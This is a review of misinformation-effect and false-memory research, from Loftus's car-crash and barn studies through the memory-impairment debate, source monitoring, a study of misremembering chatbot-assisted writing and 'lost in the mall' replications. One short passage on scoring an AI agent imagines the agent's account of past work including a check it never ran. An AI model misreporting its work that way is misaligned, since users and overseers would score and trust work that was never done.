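# Misinformation effects and AI-induced false memories

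## How memory is rebuilt and how later information alters it

The misinformation effect occurs when people report an event less accurately after encountering false information about it. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, mostly with eyewitnesses in mind. For example, someone who saw a car accident may later hear a loaded question from a police officer or a mistaken story from another witness, and then describe something that was never there. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and describes two recent experiments in which the false information came from artificial intelligence. In one, AI chatbots interviewed witnesses and produced more false memories than a conventional interview did. In the other, people looked at AI-edited versions of pictures they had already seen, and many later remembered the edited version as the original.

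In this literature, a false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen or that happened differently. Many experiments measure false memories only by wrong answers on a memory test, but wrong answers can have causes other than a changed memory.

### Recall as rebuilding

Suppose someone tries to describe a birthday dinner from two months ago. They remember fragments, such as the noise of the room, a dish with too much salt and the person who sat opposite. They also know how birthday dinners usually go, so they add a cake, whether or not there was one. A friend has since told them that a waiter dropped a tray of glasses, and they include that too, although they were outside on the phone when it happened. The result feels like a single memory, and nothing in it marks which parts they saw, assumed or heard about later.

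Source monitoring is psychologists' term for the skill of judging where a remembered detail came from, such as whether a person saw it or read about it afterwards. When this skill fails, a dinner guest might remember a tray and believe they saw it at the dinner, when they only read about it later.

The example also shows why recollection and belief need separate names. Recollection is the experience of remembering an event, here the picture of the tray going over and the crash. Belief is accepting that the event happened. The guest may believe the friend's account of the tray but have no picture of it. They may also still picture it vividly after working out that they were outside at the time. In either case, the guest could answer "yes" to a plain question such as "Did a waiter drop a tray?"

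The idea that people rebuild an event when they recall it goes back to British psychologist Frederic Bartlett's 1932 book *Remembering*. According to its publisher, Cambridge University Press, people in Bartlett's best-known experiment read a Native American story about ghosts and retold it later. The story came from a culture very different from theirs, and they changed the details they could not understand. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct an experience when they remember it, fitting it into what they already know about how things happen. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, names Bartlett as one of the first to argue this and extends the idea from what people knew before an event to information they receive after it.

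Wagoner complains in *The Constructive Mind* that psychologists now take "reconstruction" to mean that memory is distorted, whereas Bartlett also meant the way people and groups form and use the past to meet present needs, always starting from something they have retained. That seems right. A rebuilt memory can be perfectly accurate, and true information from a friend can make it more so. Problems arise when the information is false and the person has no sign that it is.

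### Event, information, test

Experiments on the misinformation effect nearly all have the same three stages. Participants first see an event, usually in a film or a series of slides, so that the experimenter knows exactly what was in it. They then receive post-event information, which is anything a person reads, hears or sees about an event after it has happened, whether true or false. Finally, they take a memory test on the original event, minutes or days later.

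The classic form of the second stage is the leading question, whose wording suggests an answer or assumes an unestablished fact. "Where was the waiter standing when he dropped the tray?" is a leading question if nobody has established that he dropped one. A written summary, another witness's account or a doctored photograph can introduce the same false detail. An interviewer can also give confirmatory feedback, which means telling a person that their answer is correct.

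Misinformation experiments need a control group of people who see the same event and take the same test but receive no misleading information, because people also make mistakes without being misled. In one of the films that Loftus used in 1975, a man pushes a baby carriage. A week later, 26% of those who had received no suggestion about it said they had seen a woman pushing it, compared with 54% of those who had answered a question that assumed a woman was pushing it. An experimenter who tested only the second group would attribute all of its errors to suggestion, although about half of them would probably have happened anyway. The net effect is the false-memory rate in the misled group minus the rate in the control group, which here is 28 percentage points.

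### "Smashed" and "hit"

The most famous experiment in the field varied one verb in a question. *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) reports that 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, they wrote an account of the accident and then answered specific questions, including one about how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. The question used "hit" for nine students and "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" for the other four groups of nine.

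The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, which the students judged poorly. Their average estimates were 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20, 36.2 for one at 30, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two at 40. Changing the verb could shift the average estimate by nine miles per hour, while doubling the real speed shifted it by two at most.

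This could happen without any change to memory. A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 may take the verb as a hint, which Loftus and Palmer call response bias. In their second experiment, they looked for an effect that a hint about speed would not so easily explain. They showed 150 students a film of a multiple-car accident, then asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question and 50 no question about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, the students answered ten new questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 in the "hit" group and 6 of the 50 in the control group. Measured against the control group, the net effect was 20 percentage points for "smashed" and 2 for "hit".

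Students who had guessed a higher speed were also more likely to report glass, but the verb made a difference even among students who had guessed similar speeds. Of those who had said 6 to 10 miles per hour, 27% reported glass after "smashed" and 9% after "hit". Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a person perceived and what they learned afterwards merge in memory over time, until the person can no longer tell which detail came from where. A student who read "smashed" would then remember a worse accident, in which broken glass is more likely.

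The evidence for that merging is weaker than the study's fame suggests. Splitting fifty people into four speed bands leaves few in each. A number on a questionnaire is also a crude measure of how bad the crash seemed, so two students who gave the same number may have had different impressions.

Several later studies have failed to replicate the speed result. In *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024) showed 1,204 people online a nine-second clip of a crash and found no overall difference in speed estimates between "smashed" and "hit", or between "smashed" and "contacted". They list several earlier failures, including *Car Crash Speed Estimates Not Biased by Leading Questions* (Raghunath, Fultz and Sanchez, 2021). FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, also lists a failed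 2017 replication that used a collision in sport. In exploratory analyses, Holmes and colleagues did find that people who wrote shorter descriptions of the crash were more likely to show the effect. Perhaps wording has more influence when the memory is sparse. They did not ask about broken glass, the part of the original study that bears most directly on memory.

*Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, by the psychologist Rolf Zwaan, describes preparations for a large international replication, which involves 71 laboratories according to the podcast *Research as it Happens*. When Zwaan interviewed Loftus for the project, she recalled that the participants saw no broken glass but may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of the 16 students who reported broken glass were combining a real sound with the severity that the question implied, which is a milder error than imagining the glass because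 of a verb alone.

### A barn that was not there

A year later, Loftus pointed out another weakness in the "smashed" question. The verb adds information, but that information is hardly false, since the cars did run into each other. The 1975 experiments therefore used false presuppositions. A presupposition is something that must be true for a question to make sense. For example, "How fast was the car going when it ran the stop sign?" makes sense only if there was a stop sign.

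In the best known of the four experiments, 150 students watched a short video of a car accident and answered ten questions about it. For half of them, one question asked how fast a white sports car had been going when it passed the barn on a country road, although the video showed no barn. The other half were asked the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 13 of the 75 students in the first group (17.3%) and 2 of the 75 in the second (2.7%) said they had seen a barn.

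In another of the experiments, the film did contain a stop sign, and a question that assumed the sign was there raised the share of people who later reported it from 35% to 53%. The question might have strengthened an existing memory, or it might have led people to picture the scene again with a stop sign in it and later answer from that picture. Loftus calls the second possibility the construction hypothesis. Only construction can explain the reports of a barn, because nobody had a memory of a barn to strengthen.

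A sceptic could still say that the word "barn" did all the work. A participant might think: I remember something about a barn, so I suppose I saw one. To test this, Loftus showed 150 people a film shot from inside a car that ends up hitting the baby carriage. One group of 50 then answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that took the same five things for granted, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. The control group answered only filler questions. A week later all three groups answered the direct questions, with these percentages saying "yes":

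| Item not in the film | Control group | Earlier direct question | Earlier false presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Truck at the beginning | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Center line on the country road | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26 | 36 | 54 |
| Barn | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Mean | 8.4 | 15.6 | 29.2 |

Asking directly about an absent thing may have slightly distorted memory, though the difference between the first two columns was not statistically significant. Questions that took the thing's presence for granted had a much larger effect, a net 20.8 points. About two-thirds of that effect remains when the comparison is with people who were asked about the same items directly.

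A planted detail could also influence people who did not repeat it. In the remaining experiment, 40 students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Half then answered a question that mentioned "the four demonstrators", and the other half answered one that mentioned twelve. A week later, the first group remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average and the second 8.85. Very few students reported the number from their question, and the difference remained when those who did were excluded. Most students seem to have compromised between the number they had seen and the number they had read.

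### The stop sign and the yield sign

The suggestions and the tests were all in words. A test in words might lead people to recall the questionnaire's wording instead of what they saw in the film. *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) therefore tested people with pictures.

In their first full experiment, 195 students watched 30 color slides, for about three seconds each, in which a red Datsun reaches a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw a stop sign at the junction, and the others saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, the 17th of which was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the sign. One version of this question mentioned a stop sign and the other a yield sign, so the wording matched the slide for 95 students and contradicted it for 100. After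 spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students saw slides in pairs and tried to pick the one from the original series. The correct sign was chosen by 75% of the students whose question had matched the slide and 41% of those whose question had not, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The usually quoted gap of 34 points combines any benefit from reading the right sign with any harm from reading the wrong one, and separating the two requires a neutral group. The next experiment, with 90 new participants, included a neutral group of 30 whose question mentioned only an intersection. Correct choices came from 21 of the 30 who read the right sign, 19 of the 30 who read about no sign and 13 of the 30 who read the wrong one, so most of the gap was due to harm. Compared with the neutral question, the wrong sign raised errors from 11 in 30 to 17 in 30, a net effect of 20 points,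 the same as for the broken glass.

An experiment with 648 students then varied when the wrong information was given. When it came straight after the slides, 46% chose the right sign at the later test. When it came just before the test, up to a week after the slides, only 31.5% did. A likely reason is a failure of discrepancy detection, which means noticing that new information conflicts with what one remembers. People whose memory of the sign has faded are less likely to notice the conflict. Those given misleading information late were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

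The effect also appeared without traffic signs or leading questions. In the last experiment, 80 people saw slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph description of it, supposedly written by someone who had had much more time to study the slides. If a slide had shown skis leaning against a tree, the description might mention a shovel instead. People chose the right slide 70.8% of the time when the description left the detail out and 55.3% when it got the detail wrong. Of these 1970s designs, this one is the most similar to reading a summary of something one has already seen.

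### Changed reports and changed memories

These experiments leave little doubt that false information changes what people report. It may also change what they remember, but that is an inference, and there are other possible explanations for the changed reports.

A participant may remember the stop sign, notice that the questionnaire said "yield", and choose the yield sign because the experimenter seems to want that answer. Psychologists call clues to the expected answer demand characteristics. Loftus and colleagues tested for this in 1978 by explaining the study's purpose to participants afterwards and asking which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 people who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen wrongly, only two said they had seen one sign and read about the other. This suggests that most were not just trying to please the experimenter,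 although people may be reluctant to take back an answer they have just given.

In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) replicated the traffic-sign study online, using an accident video made in the game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from supposed co-witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls. The researchers then gave participants four options instead of two and had them bet points on their answers according to their confidence, so anyone who answered just to please the experimenter risked losing points. The effect shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that compliance probably explains some of the classic result but not all of it.

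Another possibility is that many participants never noticed the sign, so the question filled a gap in their memory without altering anything. Loftus and colleagues gave 90 people a diagram of the junction right after the slides and asked them to fill in what they remembered. About 45% put in the correct sign, and more than half did so when the diagram included a car to draw their attention to the spot. A good number had therefore noticed the sign. For the others, gap-filling remains a good explanation, as it does for the barn.

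Even when someone noticed the stop sign and now sincerely reports a yield sign, the original memory may be gone, or it may still exist but the person recalls the newer one instead. The 1978 paper says its data cannot settle which.

### Scoring an agent from memory

The same three stages can occur in ordinary work with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user over many steps or sessions. The work is the event. The post-event information is the agent's account, meaning what it later tells the user about past work or conversations, such as what the user asked for last week, what the agent did about it, and what went wrong. A retrospective rating takes the place of the test. This is a score the user gives after an interaction has ended, based on what they then remember or believe about it, so the user gives a judgement rather than recalling a fact.

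The wording of a question can affect what people report about their own lives, as well as about films of strangers' accidents. Loftus describes an unpublished study of 40 people who thought they were taking part in market research on headache products. Those asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week, compared with 0.7 for those asked the same question with "occasionally" in place of "frequently".

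*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested source monitoring for work that people share with an AI. Participants wrote up solutions to problems, some with AI support and some without, and later said whether each idea and text had been theirs alone. According to the study's subtitle, users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it.

A user who is unsure what happened in a long task may rely on the agent's account to fill the gaps. If the account includes a false detail, such as a check the agent never ran, the user may in good faith score work that was never done, and nobody could detect the error from the score alone.

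## What happens to the original memory

Psychologists argued through the 1980s and early 1990s about whether misled people still have their original memory. Their experiments often used the same set of slides, in which a maintenance man comes into an office to repair a chair and steals a $20 bill and a calculator. Suppose the slides show him using a hammer. Viewers then read a description of the theft, which mentions a screwdriver for the misled group and just "a tool" for the control group. On a later test, some misled viewers say they saw a screwdriver.

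### Five explanations for a wrong answer

Loftus believed in the 1970s that the false detail changes the stored record, so that the memory of the screwdriver replaces the memory of the hammer and no better question can recover it. A milder view is that the record of the hammer survives but is harder to retrieve, because the screwdriver comes to mind first. Psychologists call both memory impairment, since either way the description has made the person worse at remembering the hammer.

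In the other explanations, the description does not change the memory of the hammer. A person may remember both tools but confuse their sources. They may never have noticed the hammer and fill the gap from the description, or they may remember the hammer but defer to the experimenter.

All five can produce a wrong answer when the test offers a choice between a hammer and a screwdriver. They differ in what they predict for other tests:

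| Explanation | Choice between the hammer and a tool that is new to the person | Question about where the screwdriver came from | After a truthful warning that the description was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original altered | Misled people do worse | "I saw it" | The hammer does not come back |
| Original harder to retrieve | Misled people do worse, unless the test revives the memory | Either answer | The hammer may come back with the right cue |
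| Sources confused | No difference | "I saw it", less often after careful thought | Some people still report the screwdriver |
| Gap filled | No difference | Often "I read it" | People guess |
| Deference to the experimenter | No difference | "I read it" | People report the hammer |

Several of these can be true at once, even of the same person. Someone who never noticed the hammer may also come to believe they saw a screwdriver.

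### A test without the false answer

In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985), Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out that misled people could do badly on the standard test without having lost any memory.

Suppose that 40% of people remember the hammer, whether or not anyone misleads them. In the control group, the other 60% have to guess between hammer and screwdriver. Half of them guess right, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70%. In the misled group, suppose half of the 60% remember the screwdriver from the description and choose it. The remaining 30% guess, and half of them guess right, so the group scores 40 + 15 = 55%. That is 15 points lower than the control group, although the description made nobody forget the hammer.

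More generally, if *m* is the share of people who remember the original and *a* is the share of the rest who adopt the false detail, the gap between the groups is *a*(1 − *m*)/2. This would produce the 20-point gap between the neutral and misleading questions in the 1978 traffic-sign study if about 27% of people remembered the sign and slightly more than half of the others adopted the one mentioned in the question.

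McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test so that people choose between the original item and a new one, such as a hammer and a wrench, and the screwdriver is not an option. People who adopted the screwdriver now have to guess, like everyone else who does not remember the hammer, and people who would have deferred to the description no longer can. If 40% remember the hammer and half of the other 60% guess correctly, the misled group scores 40 + 30 = 70%, the same as the controls. If the description had damaged memories of the hammer, however, fewer than 40% would remember it and the score would fall.

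McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with the theft slides. On the standard test, controls were right 72% of the time and misled people 37%, a larger gap than in the traffic-sign study. On the modified test, controls averaged about 75% and misled people about 72%, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the six experiments. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence that misleading information impairs memory for the original event.

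Gap-filling alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 72% to 37%. By the same arithmetic, a control score of 72% means that 44% of people remembered the original. Misled people should then have scored at least 44%, even if everyone who didn't remember the original had adopted the false detail. Some people who did remember it probably chose the other answer, for example because they trusted the description more than their own memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza also allowed for this possibility, which still isn't evidence of damage to memory.

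### What the modified test can miss

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) did not accept this conclusion. In *The Fate of Memory*, they called the idea of no impairment plausible but replied that the modified test might be too insensitive to detect impairment. They also pointed to blends, memories that combine what a person saw with what they were told later. The compromise estimates in Loftus's experiment with the demonstrators may be an example. Blends are hard to explain if people pick one of two intact memories or fill a gap, although someone could also work out a compromise when answering.

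The complaint about sensitivity is arithmetically correct. Suppose the description erases a quarter of the memories of the hammer, so that 30% of misled people remember it instead of 40%. The other 70% guess, half of them correctly, so the group scores 65% on the modified test. One person in ten has lost the memory, but the score falls by only five points because half of those people guess right. An experimenter would need roughly 1,400 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

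*Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) pools 48 comparisons from 13 articles and chapters that had used the modified test, excluding four in which nearly everyone had answered correctly. Across the other 44, controls were right 75.8% of the time and misled people 71.7%, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Misled people did worse in 30 of the 40 comparisons that were not ties. A simple count of significant results would instead favor McCloskey and Zaragoza, because only 14 of the 44 comparisons had shown a significant effect individually.

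The 4.1-point gap reflects only about half of the memory loss, because people who don't remember the original can still guess correctly. If people either remember the original or guess, the scores imply that about 52% of controls and 43% of misled people remembered it. On that assumption, misleading information reduced the share who remembered the original by roughly one-sixth.

That estimate is rough, partly because five of the 14 significant comparisons, including every gap of 12 points or more, came from studies of children's suggestibility. Without those five, the average gap falls to about 2.6 points, which means a smaller loss but is still too consistent across the remaining 39 comparisons to attribute to chance. Unpublished studies are probably less of a concern here than is usual for pooled results, because researchers on one side of the debate wanted to publish null results and did.

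Payne and colleagues also found that the effect was larger when control groups did better. Controls averaged 81.1% in the comparisons with a significant effect and 73.6% in the others. Part of the reason is that when controls score close to 50%, hardly anyone remembers the original, so there is little memory to damage. Sampling error could also produce this correlation, because an unusually high control score widens the gap. But sampling error should produce large gaps in the opposite direction about as often, and those were rare.

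### Separate questions about each item

In *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, Tversky and Tuchin (1989) offered another reason why the modified test might miss a change in memory. The slides also showed a can of Coke on a desk. A person who has forgotten the brand can still choose correctly between Coke and Sunkist if they are sure there was no Sunkist.

They therefore asked about each brand separately. They showed the theft slides to 72 Stanford students. The two details that mattered were the brand of the can and the title of a magazine. Each student read a description that gave the wrong brand or title for one of these and used only the word "soft-drink" or "magazine" for the other, so each student served as their own control. The students then marked 32 statements true or false and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Statements about each of the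 three possible brands and titles appeared at different points in the test.

Students accepted the item they had seen in the slides 65% of the time when the description had not misled them about it, and 43% when it had. Misled students accepted the false item from the description 62% of the time. Students wrongly accepted items that had appeared in neither the slides nor the description 24% of the time, whether or not they had been misled. Misled students were therefore no worse at rejecting a new brand, which could explain why they also did well on the modified test.

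Students who wrongly accepted the false item were more confident on average (3.6) than those who correctly rejected it (3.0). Some students still remembered the original item, however. For the detail they had been misled about, 19% of students said they had seen both the original item and the false one, which was nearly half of all those who recognized the original.

Tversky and Tuchin compared this with retroactive interference, in which later learning makes earlier learning harder to recall without necessarily destroying it. For example, if people learn a list of word pairs and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, they become worse at recalling the first list. Some people can still recall both partners when asked for both. Tversky and Tuchin thought that misleading information mostly works the same way, though they could not rule out overwriting in some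 cases.

McCloskey and Zaragoza also argued that, on the separate questions, a student who remembered only the 7-Up from the description might reject Coke by reasoning that there had been only one can. Tversky and Tuchin replied that the office was cluttered enough for several cans and that few people would reason this way in the middle of a long test.

The objection is a bit stronger than that, but it can't explain the whole drop in acceptance. If students with no memory of the can said "yes" to Coke as often as they did to a brand that was never there, which was 24% of the time, then an acceptance rate of 65% means that about 54% remembered the item and the other 11 points were lucky guesses. If every student without a memory had picked up "7-Up" from the description and ruled out Coke, acceptance would have fallen to 54%. It fell to 43%, so the rest of the drop must come from students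 who would otherwise have said "yes" from memory. They may have been unable to retrieve the original, or they may have remembered it and trusted the description instead.

Robert Belli independently found much the same thing in *Influences of Misleading Postevent Information* (1989). He also used yes-or-no questions with a version of the theft experiment, but he asked only one question about each detail, so nobody had to reconcile answers about different brands. Misled people were again substantially worse at recognizing what they had seen. The paper's subtitle, *Misinformation Interference and Acceptance*, refers to two processes that Belli treats as compatible: false information interferes with the original memory, and people also accept it as an answer when they have nothing better.

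### Source monitoring

By this point both sides agreed that many misled people had information from both the slides and the description. These people then had to work out which information came from which source. According to the source-monitoring theory developed by Marcia Johnson and colleagues, people judge a memory's source from its qualities, such as how much visual detail it has, what time and place it brings to mind, how they felt, and whether they recall the effort of thinking it up. When those qualities are not enough to identify the source, people use rougher cues, such as how familiar something seems or how easily it comes to mind.

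Someone who reads that the maintenance man picked up a screwdriver may picture him doing it, drawing on a detailed memory of the man, the chair and the office. A week later, that image may seem much like a memory of a slide. The experiments also gave people little reason to keep track of which details came from the slides and which from the text. Tversky and Tuchin, following McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure, told students that the study was about whether words or pictures were better for memory, and asked them to pay close attention to both.

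If careless source judgments cause the errors, then asking people to think about sources should reduce them. Stephen Lindsay and Johnson tested this in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source* (1989). People looked at a picture and then read a description that included things the picture did not show. Those who took an ordinary yes-or-no memory test often said they had seen the suggested things. Others had to say whether each thing had been in the picture, the text, both or neither, and for them the effect disappeared. People evidently had the information they needed to answer correctly, but the yes-or-no test did not lead them to use it.

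Lindsay and Johnson also had people read the false description before seeing the picture. People still reported false details as part of the picture. Overwriting cannot explain this, because they had no memory of the picture to overwrite when they read the description. A person who confuses the two sources can make the same mistake in either order.

However, asking about sources does not always eliminate the error. Lindsay (1990), in *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details*, told people before the test that the description contained no correct answers to any of the questions. Anyone who remembered that "screwdriver" came from the description had a good reason not to say it, so deference is an unlikely explanation for any false details that people still reported. People still reported false details as things they had seen when they had received the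 description in circumstances much like those in which they had seen the slides. They largely avoided this when the circumstances had been clearly different, but they still recalled the original details less well than people who had not been misled, which suggests that the description also interfered somewhat with the memory itself.

In *Source Misattributions and the Suggestibility of Eyewitness Memory* (1994), Zaragoza and Sean Lane asked people whether they remembered seeing each item or had come across it in the later questions or text. Misled people sometimes claimed to remember seeing things they had only read about, and they did so more often when a question assumed the false detail than when a description included it. This fits Loftus's construction hypothesis, since a question about the screwdriver makes people picture it, while they can read past the word in a paragraph. Zaragoza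 had argued that the original memory was unharmed, and her work was now providing some of the best evidence that people can sincerely misremember what they saw. These positions are consistent because people can form a false memory of a screwdriver without any damage to their memory of the hammer.

Source monitoring is now the dominant account of how people remember where information came from, according to the survey of memory research in *The AI Memory Gap*. Gap-filling and compliance probably explain some wrong answers that source monitoring does not. The pooled results and Lindsay's experiment also point to a modest loss in people's ability to retrieve the original memory.

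The claim that started the debate, that false information overwrites the original memory, has the least support. It may sometimes be true, but a memory test can't prove it, because a person who fails to recall a detail, such as a hammer, may have lost it for good or may only need a cue that nobody has tried.

### Forgetting which ideas came from a chatbot

Source monitoring should be particularly hard for people who write with a chatbot. The chatbot's text is about their own problem, they can edit it, and it ends up in the same document as their own sentences. *The AI Memory Gap* tested how well 184 people in the United States and Britain could tell the chatbot's text from their own after about a week.

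In the first session, participants listed five ideas, each a few keywords long, for each of eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They worked alone on half of the problems and used a chatbot for the other half. When they used it, they could paste its text and delete parts of it but not type their own, so they couldn't ignore it. They then wrote one sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again alone for half and with the chatbot for the rest. In the second session, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on an idea, they said whether they had come up with it alone or with the chatbot, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with the chatbot.

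These are the percentages of correct answers, as estimated by a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the data:

| Idea | Sentence | Source of idea correct | Source of sentence correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7 | 79.0 |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3 | 89.2 |

People were most accurate when they had worked entirely alone and least accurate when they had combined working alone with using the chatbot. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants correctly identified the idea's source only 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. About 62% of the time, they claimed the idea as theirs alone.

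Some of this may be inference more than memory. The test showed participants the sentence but not the original keywords, so someone who recognized their own sentence could reasonably have assumed that the idea was theirs too. Similar reasoning could explain the opposite error, crediting AI with one's own idea after the chatbot had written the sentence. Estimates from a second model, meant to separate memory from guessing, also suggest that people often guessed. When participants recognized a solution, they truly remembered the source of the idea an estimated 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and AI with sentences. These are rough averages because the model did not capture how much answers varied from one solution to another.

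The participants did not seem to know which of their answers were likely to be wrong. For ideas that came from the chatbot and sentences they had written alone, their confidence in the source of the idea averaged 80 out of 100, and it did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On average, they estimated their overall score on idea sources at 1.12 times their real score.

These are failures of source monitoring, but they are not a misinformation effect. In the theft experiments, people receive a false detail after the event and later remember it as part of the event. In this study, the chatbot was part of the event, and participants were wrong only about who had supplied the ideas they had worked on. Nobody gave them false information between the two sessions, so the study had no misled group and its error rates are not net effects. The comparison with unaided work measures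 how much harder it is to remember sources after using AI.

Participants in the study said they remembered working on about 27% of the sentences they had never seen. The figure was 39% for new sentences about problems they had worked on and 18% for sentences about unfamiliar problems. Participants made these errors even without a misleading account, probably because the subject was familiar.

A small change would turn this into a misinformation experiment. Before the second session, the chatbot could tell some participants who had come up with each idea, with some of the answers wrong, and tell a control group nothing. Going by the 37.7%, many participants would have had no reliable memory to contradict the chatbot.

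## Suggested memories of whole events

The barn in Loftus's 1975 experiment was a small addition to something people had really seen, a car driving along a country road. To remember an event that never happened, a person has to supply the setting as well, along with other people, a sequence of actions and some feeling about it. Psychologists disagreed over whether misinformation about the hammer and the screwdriver damaged the original memory, but that question does not arise here because there is no original memory. They argue instead about whether the person remembers the event, merely believes it happened, or is describing something similar that really did.

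This research began in the 1990s, when some psychologists feared that therapists looking for forgotten childhood abuse were creating memories of it by suggestion. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested suggestion with a much milder event, getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five. Their 1995 study, usually called "Lost in the Mall", is now in most introductory psychology textbooks. Expert witnesses have also cited it in court, including at the trial of the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

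### A relative's word and two interviews

The procedure depends on a relative the participant trusts. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (2025) describes a study of 24 college students. A parent or adult sibling of each student supplied three true stories from the student's childhood, confirmed that the student had not got lost in a mall at about age five, and told the researchers where the family used to shop and who went along. The researchers used these details to write a fourth, false story. In every version, the child got lost for a long time, an elderly woman found the child crying, and the child rejoined the family.

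The students received all four stories in a booklet, as if the relative had supplied every one, and wrote down what they remembered of each. A researcher interviewed them one to two weeks later, and again one to two weeks after that. By the end, six of the 24 (25%) reported remembering all or part of the false event. Loftus and Pickrell called this an "existence proof" and said they could not estimate how many people in general would do the same. With so few students, the range of error around the 25% figure is wide, from about 12% to 45%.

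In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland, after publicly registering their methods and analyses. In one of their false stories, a five-year-old runs ahead to the sweets aisle of Dunnes Stores in Charleville and then can't find their mother. The video-call interviews lasted 20 to 30 minutes. Interviewers encouraged people who remembered nothing to imagine and speculate, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". *Unringing the bell* reports that almost all the relatives were mothers and that the participants were successfully debriefed afterwards.

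Such imagining could lead to a failure of source monitoring. People who know the shop and trust an account that seems to come from their mother can easily picture the aisles and their own panic. Two weeks later, they may mistake that picture for a memory. One participant who had remembered nothing at the previous interview described running down the stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt.

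Coders found a full or partial memory of the false event in 18 people's booklets, 24 people's first interviews and 43 people's second interviews. The study is known for the last figure, which is 35% of participants. Reports of true events also rose, from 75% to 87%, so the interviews drew out more reports of both true and false events.

The 35% has no baseline subtracted from it, because the study had no control group of people who answered the same questions without being told that they had once got lost. The study relied instead on a relative's denial that the event had happened, and relatives forget things too. Murphy and colleagues turned away 63 other people, about a third of everyone who started, because their relatives said they might have got lost in a shopping mall as children. The experience is therefore common, and some of the remaining participants' mothers had probably forgotten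 it. Only three participants claimed to remember the event at all three stages: in the booklet, at the end of the interviews, and after learning that the story was false. Leaving them out lowers the rate to 33%, although other participants could have recovered a real memory after the booklet stage.

### What counts as remembering

Coders in the replication recorded a full memory when someone clearly remembered most of the event, and a partial memory when there was any element of memory, "however minor". They did not count people's suppositions that they would have been upset. They did count as partial the response of one person who only vaguely remembered a nice elderly lady and the relief of finding their mother again. Of the 43 false memories, 33 were partial and 10 were full. Partial memories made up 27% of answers about both the true events and the false one, but full memories made up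 61% of answers about the true events and 8% of those about the false one.

Two coders read each transcript and often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so a third coder settled the differences.

Participants claimed fewer memories than the coders attributed to them. Before revealing that one story was false, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered each event. Only 17 people (14%) said they remembered getting lost, and eight of them had already reported a memory in the booklet. The other nine, 7% of the sample, first said they remembered it after the interviews began. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. This is a false belief but hardly a failure of memory, since most people would trust their mother about something that happened when they were five.

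Studies are hard to compare because each has defined false memory in its own way. Some researchers required people to add their own details, while others counted anyone who rated their recall above zero and whose account the parents could not confirm. Published rates for healthy young adults range from 0% to 65%. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, therefore recoded the final interview transcripts of 423 people from eight studies. The false events included a hot-air balloon ride, trouble with a teacher and a punch bowl spilled at a wedding.

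A separate pair of coders rated each feature of the transcripts, such as how far the person accepted the story, how much they added to it and how much they seemed to see or hear. The researchers then sorted people into these categories:

| Category | What the transcript showed | Share of people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate imagery and added detail | 11.1 |
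| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, imagery and added detail | 10.8 |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with some imagery and added detail | 8.5 |
| Accepted | Some acceptance of the event, but too little for a memory | 23.0 |
| Rejected | A vivid description from someone who said they did not remember the event | 10.4 |
| No memory | No sign of acceptance or memory | 36.2 |

The first three categories add up to the headline rate of 30.4%. The same transcripts give a rate of 11% if only robust memories are counted, or 22% if full memories are counted too. Adding the accepted cases to the first three categories, to include belief, gives 53%.

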